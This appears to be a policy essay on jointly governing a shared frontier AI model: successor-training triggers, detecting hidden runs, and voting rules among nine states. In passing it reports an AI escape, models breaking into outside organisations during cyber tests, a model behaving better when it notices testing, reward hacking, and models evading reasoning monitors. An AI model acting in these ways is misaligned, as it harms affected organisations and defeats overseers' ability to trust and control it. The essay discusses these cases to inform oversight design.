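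Compensation provides only money, however. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux Nation about $100 million for land that the United States had seized a century earlier in breach of a treaty. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A state that had invested in an AI company to make sure it had a good model might likewise want the model rather than money.

The United States can also cut off foreign users without affecting anyone's shares. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to its Claude Mythos 5 model on June 2, 2026. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The department lifted the order on July 1, after its stated reason had proved to be exaggerated. A European shareholder would have lost access along with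 other foreign users.

### A laboratory for the middle powers

A state that wants secure use of a good model, and not just a share of the profits, needs a developer under its own control. Few states can afford one alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint laboratory for "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial research talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier separately. Without such a laboratory, these countries have to choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind by not using them.

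The laboratory would have a few core sites and could use data centres in several member countries. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for rights to the models. They would oversee the managers but let them make quick decisions. They would not ask anyone else to stop training, because the laboratory "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. Guaranteed access would make members harder to coerce, and a good model of their own would give them more bargaining power in negotiations.

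Extending shared custody to training would give states that already share a model joint control over every successor that their own laboratory trained. It would not affect successors trained by anyone else, so its value depends heavily on whether the laboratory could keep up with other developers.

The first difficulty is cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, when the leading cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion. These are rough extrapolations that leave out researchers' pay, and a company may carry out several such projects a year. European countries have agreed to set up a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, with somewhat over €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries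 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. On the *Blueprint*'s projections, that would not pay for one leading training run in 2027.

Anthropic's plans suggest that staying at the frontier costs much more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Much of that computing will presumably serve customers, so a laboratory that only trained models would need less, but it would also have less revenue to pay for the next training run.

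Chips are another obstacle. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's working AI computing capacity at about a tenth of America's and expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. The EU plans five large sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If all five worked on one training run at the rate assumed in earlier examples, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days. This would require distributed training, in which data centres far apart work on the same model, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models. Most of the chips would also be American, so the United States could refuse to sell more.

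If the laboratory had algorithms as good as the leading developer's but used a tenth of the computation, its model would be about 9 ECI points, or eight months, behind, according to the formula of Ho and colleagues. Open-weight models have lately been only four months behind on average. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can restrict such models, and that governments will probably stop developers from releasing the most dangerous ones. If governments do, a joint model eight months behind the frontier could be the best that its members can rely on. If they don't, the members will have spent billions on a model worse than those they could download for free.

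The laboratory could narrow the gap with better algorithms. Abecassis and colleagues want it to pursue new methods and reliability, which companies in sensitive industries need, instead of matching American spending. They also hope to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who may have spent years at American companies, and citations are an imperfect guide to who can run a huge training project.

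Leicht is more pessimistic in *The Moonshot*, because even well-funded companies struggle to stay near the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, now rents computing power to Anthropic. This is a serious warning for a laboratory that would start with less money and have to satisfy several governments. A more modest option is for companies to combine, as Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha did in a partnership that Fortune (2026) reported in April.

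### The danger of a developer without rivals

Some people would oppose a sole joint developer even if governments could easily agree to create one. If a president, a faction of officials or the project's own managers took control of it, nobody else would have a comparable model to use in resisting them. Its honest mistakes would also be harder to notice, since no other developer would be doing similar work.

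Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes several ways in which merging Western projects would concentrate power. The single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced. It would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so the rest of society might get weaker ones. It would probably work more closely with the US government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover whether someone had given the AI a secret loyalty by training it to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone.

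Good design could reduce these dangers, for example by requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or to publish its risk assessments. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A monopoly has no competitors to take its customers, so it may lose nothing by breaking its own rules, and it will be much more powerful by the time it wants to break them.

Recent accidents give the argument about mistakes mixed support. In July 2026, the month of the OpenAI escape, Anthropic searched the records of its cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. A sole developer would have had no other company's accident to learn from, but competition did not prevent the errors at either company.

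Hadshar and Davidson call it "very unclear" whether centralising development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a developer that was free to pause.

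Their analysis also gives uncontrolled development less support than it may seem to. Among other improvements to a world with several projects, they suggest a central body that must approve the training of significantly more capable AI, which is a permit system. Their argument about power is therefore against a monopoly, and a state could accept all of it and still want a joint veto.

Another of their suggestions would need no veto over training. The leading project would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as its best one. Buyers would then never be more than about 9 ECI points behind. If the nine states had the same right, they could replace their shared model whenever the leader moved ahead. However, very capable weights would be held in more places, giving thieves more opportunities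 to steal them.

### Whether a coalition is enough of a check

MacAskill shares the worry about power, but argues in the Forethought paper on an international project that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member will fear that another could dominate it, so it will insist on checks before joining. A would-be dictator would also have to win over leaders in several countries, most of whom probably have no such ambition. Encrypted weights and kill switches would help the other members enforce those checks.

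This is a good reply to the fear that one government will capture the developer, but it is weaker than it first appears because MacAskill deliberately limits the other members' influence to a few major decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as "letting the US call the shots day to day". A coalition also doesn't help much with shared mistakes, because nine governments that rely on the same researchers and tests may all believe that a dangerous model is safe.

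Rival companies can check one another only as long as they remain rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from catching up. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative. If it happened under open competition, the winner would have no remaining rivals and no coalition partners with kill switches, so its own government might be the only institution able to restrain it.

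### What outsiders could not stop

The drawback of this view is that shareholders and customers cannot stop a dangerous successor. Suppose Canada owned 5% of an American company and believed that its next model might escape human control. Canada could vote against the training run, but the other shareholders could outvote it. It could sell its shares, but another investor would buy them and the company would carry on. It could stop using the company's products or ban them at home, but neither would protect Canadians from an accident in Texas.

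In an online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom describes the model as a "dual veto" because a project would need the support of both the company and the host government. That is one more veto than a purely governmental project would have, but the host would be the only government with a veto. Other states would have to hope that the US government shared their fears.

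Members of a joint laboratory would have a say over only its own models. If they refused to train a dangerous model, a competitor could train it the following month. The laboratory would also be one more developer under pressure to keep up. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that such a partnership would not automatically favour safety, though they think it would be freer than a private company to put trustworthiness ahead of speed.

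Bostrom does mention one device that could stop a successor. Foreign countries might each hold a key that sends regular signals to American data centres, which would shut down if too few signals arrived. He intends this to protect investors from confiscation. If the same countries used their keys to halt a training run that frightened them, they would be jointly controlling development, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

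Without authority over the training of successors, the original custody arrangement becomes largely symbolic. The nine states could go on guarding their model, but once a rival had an equally good one, anyone who disliked the states' conditions could use the rival's instead. This might not trouble a state that mainly wanted income or access, but it would defeat the purpose of a state that joined to prevent anyone from holding superior AI alone.

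Bostrom's model leaves room for international agreements, which he suggests could develop gradually around the companies. If governments later agreed to control training as well, they would have something like a permit system. By then the leading company and its host might be much further ahead and have less reason to agree.

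## Which training runs count as successors, and whether they can be detected

Before a training run starts, nobody can know for certain whether the new model will match or exceed the held one. A monopoly, a permit system and a halt therefore all need a trigger, a measurable quantity that brings a run under the rule. There are three main candidates:

| Trigger | When inspectors can measure it | What it misses |
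|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Before the run, from the chips and the planned time | Gains from better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss, such as perplexity | During and after pretraining | Gains from post-training |
| Tested capability | After post-training | Abilities that the tests do not cover or the developer hides |

### The 10^27 limit and the models of 2026

A training run's FLOP count is a useful trigger because a joint body can calculate it in advance without seeing the model. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the trigger at 10^27 FLOP.

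In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. These models used at most a tenth of the compute in the draft's limit, so the limit would have missed them even if no developer cheated.

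The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that they may have needed more than 10^26 FLOP, and he suggests 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable 5. That would still be less than a third of the limit. Nesov guesses that the first Anthropic model to exceed 10^27 FLOP would be the one whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027.

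However, outsiders' estimates deserve little trust. On November 30 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure suggests this figure was several times too high for many frontier models.

The draft in the Forethought paper lets the joint institution change the limit as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a limit that keeps catching the same capability must fall to

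limit after t years = 10^27 / g^t

The paper appeared on January 26, 2026, a little over ten months before Kaplan's disclosure. Using the central estimate of Ho and colleagues and the two ends of their LLaMA range, the limit would have had to fall this fast:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the limit to halve | Limit on December 4, 2026 | Limit in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
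| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 7.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

On the central estimate, an institution that had lowered the limit every day since January would still have missed most of this year's Claude models, because the limit started too high.

Since June, Anthropic has asked American lawmakers to set the training-compute threshold for large developers at 10^25 FLOPs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Sacks objects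 that it would raise costs for smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. The lower threshold would also not last long, because at sixfold yearly gains, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress.

Counting a training run's operations is also difficult because chips can work faster by using shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips complete 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Inspectors who estimate a run's size from its chips and length could be wrong by that factor if they don't know which format the developer used.

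According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. A limit on single runs does not restrict the total computation used for these purposes.

### Perplexity as an earlier warning

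Pachocki's proposal measures what pretraining has produced instead of what went into it. Testers take a text that the model did not see in training and record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so its average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, or just the loss.

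OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November scored 0.732.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other training methods mainly harness it. If so, the pretraining loss can summarise a wide range of abilities in one number. Unlike a benchmark, it has no maximum score to reach, and it may provide warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. For the holders of a shared model, its main advantage is that they can measure it before the run ends. In the earlier example of an 87-day run, if pretraining takes the first 60 days,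 the joint body could check the loss on day 60 and stop the run before the company began reinforcement learning.

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric for limits, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But a limit's effect would be hard to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. From a loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in two and a half months at the recent pace, or about a year and a half at the old one.

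### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compares loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
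| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only within one company. AECI scores also differ from Epoch's public scores because Anthropic adds many benchmarks of its own. Fable 5.2, for example, scores 179.4 on one scale and 174 on the other.

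A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This is a particular problem for shared custody, because a member that got permission to train the held model further could turn it into a successor without changing its pretraining loss.

The same table also gives Pachocki some support. Between Fable 5 and the November model, loss fell by 0.025 and the score rose by more than 16 points. The two measures have mostly moved together this year at Anthropic, but not at OpenAI, where loss began falling much faster without a matching jump in capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, a skill that raises benchmark scores but that loss does not measure.

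Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, or train partly toward some goal other than predicting the next token, and report a higher loss without making its product worse. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look worse on capability tests, it would have to sell a weaker model or cheat in a way that auditors have a better chance of catching.

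The third objection is that capping pretraining alone could make models less safe. Companies would probably respond by taking smaller pretrained models and applying much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this training, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points by bad means. Kaplan also reports automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

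This evidence is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the auditors. Monitoring could also become harder, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out the reasoning that monitors rely on. Kaplan responds that the monitoring models will improve too, which is plausible but unproven.

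He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Testing the finished model

Capability tests come closest to measuring what defines a successor. The holders have an advantage over other regulators because they own the model that a possible successor is compared against, so they can give both models the same new questions and see which does better. They would have to fix the tools and answer length in advance, since a model that looks weaker on short answers may be stronger on long ones.

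No one can test the new model until it exists. In the 87-day example, the final test could not begin until about day 94, counting the week's pause after pretraining. Developers can estimate the result from smaller runs, but o1 and o3 show how much post-training can add to a given pretrained model.

Tests also have to cover unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three of Anthropic's, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, and Anthropic was already using it internally. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. A model that scored below the limit in March could also exceed it by June after further post-training.

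Good tests are getting scarce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. This matters for safety rules because, as the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains, companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it is not capable enough to be very dangerous, and an easy test can't show that. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had already warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role such rules give them. Comparing a new model directly with the held one avoids part of this problem, but only while the questions are hard enough to separate the two.

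The holders could use all three triggers in turn. Developers would have to declare any run above a low compute limit, perhaps 10^25 FLOP. At the first stop, inspectors would use the loss to check whether the model was stronger than the developer had predicted. Whether the developer had to deposit the model would depend on the final test. The low limit would put many harmless runs on the joint body's list, but declaring a run is much less of a burden than waiting for a permit.

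### Finding runs that nobody declares

All of this assumes the joint body knows about the run. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who continues in secret while others pause may gain the lead, according to 龙, in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*.

The simplest tool is a chip registry, which would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors would visit a sample of sites and count the chips. Because few companies make these chips, a registry could cover nearly all new ones, but it would have to rely on sales records for those already in use. The registry would limit how large a hidden run could be. At the rate used in earlier examples, a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 79,000 chips, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs about 7,900. A registry accurate enough to enforce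 MacAskill's original limit might therefore be far too inaccurate for models like this year's.

A registry also shows only where the chips are, so inspectors need access to the data centre and its records to learn what the chips are computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by task, with the chip-hours, the user and the model involved, and publish how much goes to making models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of how the company divides its computing.

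Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has broadly moved its chips from research to serving customers, but not to rule out the training of a successor. In a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 48 days.

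The fullest study of the problem is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. States can already use satellites and spies to track one another's chip purchases and power supply, but these methods reveal little about the computation itself, so verifying it requires the inspected state's cooperation.

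Under one scheme in the report, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that all sides had checked and trusted. The hardware might keep a tamper-proof record of what the chips did. The trusted centre could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the work and report only whether the results agreed with the developer's declaration. Inspectors would not need to read the weights or the code, which is important when the data centre belongs to an army or a rival's best company.

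Random checks work better against large violations than small ones. Suppose inspectors repeat 60 randomly chosen hours of a data centre's work. If 5% of the hours contain undeclared training, the chance that they miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If only 1% do, the chance of missing it is about 55%. Training spread over many sites is harder to notice for a similar reason. Post-training may also be hard to detect because it can look much like running a model for customers.

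Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. Their scheme therefore has to cover small sites as well as large ones. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^22 in five years, which a hundred of today's chips could finish in under four days. Nobody knows whether gains will continue at that pace, but if they did, states would need verification hardware in a very large number of ordinary computer rooms.

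According to the report, agreements to pool resources can already be verified. Members of a joint developer could therefore check what happens inside it now, but verifying that nobody trains a rival model outside it would still depend on hardware that does not yet exist.

backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, since unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than their designers expected. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If the strongest models still take well over 10^26 FLOP, large clusters remain worth watching for some time.

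### Evidence that would settle the choice

Developers could quickly settle some of the argument about triggers by giving a trusted third party the FLOP, loss and tested capability of each of their past models. The third party could then work out which models each proposed limit would have caught. Kaplan's charts allow a small version of this exercise for two companies, but without exact FLOP for each model.

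A fair comparison also needs a common measure of loss. Mowshowitz points out that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. In the earlier example, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. If another company's model gave it the same probability but split it into three tokens instead of four, its log-perplexity would be 1.39 instead of 1.04, though it predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens removes this difference. To account for differences in training data, a joint body could write new test passages of many kinds and keep them secret. OpenAI's current test text is unsuitable because it is small and consists only of the company's own code.

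Detection needs trials in real data centres. METR has carried out something close to one. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers must largely take METR's word. The United States and China would hardly accept that from each other's inspectors, so a trial should also test whether a government will believe a result when it cannot see the evidence.

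A more demanding trial would have a company carry out undeclared training runs of various sizes, with its government's consent, while inspectors tried to find them. The holders could then compare the smallest run that inspectors reliably detect with the smallest run that could match their model. If inspectors could find runs of 10^24 FLOP and a successor needed 10^26, the rule would be enforceable until better algorithms made it possible to train a successor with less than 10^24.

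## Who approves a successor, and by what vote

Even if inspectors could find every large training run, the holders of a shared model would still have to decide which runs to allow. They would have to decide several times for each successor, because a developer needs permission to start training months before anyone knows how capable the finished model will be.

### From the plan to the old model's retirement

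The earlier example of a permit involved nine states and a company that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP on a million chips, which takes about 87 days. If every step needed somebody's consent, there would be seven decisions:

| Decision | Who could take it | Main evidence | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the run | The holders | Forecasts from smaller runs, a safety case, security plans | No training |
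| Release computation | Technical staff, within limits set by the holders | Records showing that the run is following its plan | The run stops when its allowance runs out |
| Continue at a checkpoint | A board of experts | Training loss, tests, reports of incidents | The run stays paused and the developer keeps the unfinished weights |
| Begin post-training | The board or the holders | Tests of a briefly fine-tuned copy | The pretrained model stays unused |
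| Take the weights into custody | Nobody, if a fixed test score triggers it | A comparison with the held model | The developer keeps sole control |
| Deploy the model | The holders, by a large majority | Independent tests of the finished model | The successor stays locked and the old model stays in service |
| Retire or keep the old model | The holders, by a large majority | Whether the successor does the old model's work reliably | The old model stays in custody |

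A training run is easiest to refuse before it starts, when nobody has used the electricity or made anything worth stealing. Belfield compares approval at this stage with the permission that regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run should not go ahead unless those approving it are satisfied that the risk is low.

The holders could also release computation in instalments. *Keep the Future Human* describes metered licences, under which a user needs new permission after a set amount of training. Weekly instalments of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP would divide the example run into thirteen parts. The nine governments would be unlikely to vote every week, so they would probably let technical staff renew the allowance as long as the run kept to its plan. A government that objected to a renewal would then need a quick way to bring it before the other holders.

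Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out checkpoints for a project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would have to approve, by supermajority, pretraining, post-training, internal use by staff, and each expansion of the model's access to systems, data or computation. Between votes, the technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever effective computation had grown by a set factor. OpenAI has used a factor of two for its own tests, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six.

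The workload depends heavily on which of these factors is used. At 14 ECI points a year, Ho and colleagues' formula implies that effective computation grows roughly 36-fold a year. Requiring a report at each twofold increase would then produce about five reports a year, while requiring one at each sixfold increase would produce about two. If each report led to a vote among nine governments, only the larger factor looks practical.

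Permission to begin post-training should specify how much training is allowed as well as its purpose. Otherwise, holders who agreed to two weeks of safety training might find they had also agreed to a year of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

Custody differs from the other steps because inaction leaves the developer in sole control. If six of the nine states had to agree that a model counted as a successor, four states friendly to the developer could keep it out of custody by abstaining. It would be safer to have a fixed rule that any model goes into custody at once if it scores above 174 or its tests give conflicting results. The holders could argue afterwards about whether it was a successor. Taking a model into custody by mistake would cost the company some weeks of sales, but a company that wrongly kept a model could copy it.

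Deployment can range from use by the developer's own researchers to use by paying customers. When tests do not show that a model is acceptably safe, Belfield would let regulators ask for further tests, more safeguards or more post-training on different data. A failed vote therefore need not be final. However, retraining a model until it passes may teach it to pass the tests without making it much safer.

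Even if all nine states voted to deploy a joint model, an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 could still cut off access to it if it ran in American data centres. Brookings cites that order as an example of the risk to middle powers.

The old model would be useful for a while as a fallback in case the successor was faulty. Nobody can undo its deletion, so deletion should need broad agreement. Under the six-of-nine encryption, however, any four states could retire the model without a vote by destroying their parts of it.

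### Stopping or proceeding by default

Many of these votes will rest on inconclusive evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for building safety cases as nascent and finds little guidance on how to use the results of risk analysis in them. The rule for deadlocks may therefore determine the outcome of more training runs than the evidence does.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to stop at the checkpoint unless the technical team can make a convincing case for continuing, even if the team fails only because nobody yet knows how to make such a case. The standard comes from industries such as nuclear power, where American designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a very advanced model, so Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that pauses are likely to be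 necessary.

If work proceeds by default, the burden falls on whoever wants to stop it. That makes sense for minor changes. Even ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, would give automatic approval to applications that use a licensed model without making it significantly more capable. For a successor, the same default would let work go ahead even if inspectors needed another month.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now before the US Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would also require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Without that requirement, a company can go ahead with a release until the regulator blocks it.

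If a joint body must stop unless its members agree to continue, a minority has a great deal of power. Four of the nine states could hold up a successor for months, perhaps because they feared it or wanted a concession on trade. Delay also has a downside if development continues elsewhere. At its recent pace, the frontier would advance by a little over 2 ECI points during a 60-day deadlock.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his project, gave members votes in proportion to their shares under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966). The United States had about 60% of the votes. As a compromise, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. If a budget, contract or launch for the first stages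 of the system was still undecided after 60 days, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 points.

Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5% of the vote, so Europe could delay a decision for 60 days but not block it permanently, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously, possibly because they all knew that any delay would be temporary.

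The deadline suited satellites, since a bad decision would mainly waste money. With a dangerous model, the side that wanted to proceed could refuse to compromise and wait for the deadline. The holders could instead use a deadline to send the dispute to outside experts after 60 days, and keep the run paused until the experts reported.

In an emergency, stopping a training run should be much easier than restarting it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a run immediately. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. Only the board could then extend the halt for a long period or order the run to resume. One designated person would carry out the halt. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

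A joint project could give each state a similar right to stop a run for a few days, and require more states to agree to a longer stop. A hostile or merely impatient government could abuse this right. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the same danger from saboteurs among the staff, and relies on a senior approval requirement to keep false alarms short.

### The two-thirds vote in MacAskill's scheme

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought has the most precise voting rules of any plan for a joint developer. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the eight other founders would share 15%, countries in good standing would hold 10%, and later investors would hold 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals who invest would get none.

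Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include the choice of company to develop the models, constraints on the models' values, deployment, the release of weights, amendments to the treaty and enforcement.

Whether the United States could also take major decisions alone depends on which shares count. The draft treaty does not settle whether unsold shares enter the total. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could use their free shares to vote, since the board would represent only countries with more than 1% of the investment. The possibilities give quite different results:

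| Shares that vote | Total voting equity | US share of the votes | What the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100% | 52% | 14.7 more points |
| Founders, plus governments that have bought all the later shares | 90% | 58% | 8 more points |
| Founders and countries in good standing, with the later shares unsold or in private hands | 77% | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Founders only | 67% | 78% | Nothing |

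If all equity votes, the founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds. The eight smaller founders hold an average of 1.875% each, so if one of average size refused, the remaining founders would have about 65.1% and would need outside votes. The United States could also reach two-thirds without any other founder if it won the votes of outsiders holding 14.7% of the equity, out of the 33% that outsiders hold in total.

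If only the founders vote, the United States has 52 of 67 points, more than the two-thirds it needs to pass a vote alone. It can do so as long as the voting shares total no more than 78 points. If countries in good standing have no vote, other governments would have to buy more than 11 points of the later shares before the United States needed an ally. The project would sell those shares in stages, so American control would be greatest at the beginning, when the members chose the developer and wrote the first safety rules.

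MacAskill's summary adds a requirement that would solve this problem. At least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision, regardless of the size of their shares. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are only five, so they would need at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four, all important to the chip supply chain, could together block a deployment.

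Requiring this many founders to agree is the real check on the United States. The requirement appears in the summary and the table of proposals, but not in the draft treaty's text or any of the footnotes. The text requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It also omits the kill switches and the rule that six founders must agree to decrypt the weights.

These are probably oversights, since MacAskill calls the paper a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. But governments would sign the treaty rather than the summary, and the treaty's current text would let the United States deploy a successor alone whenever it had two-thirds of the votes that counted.

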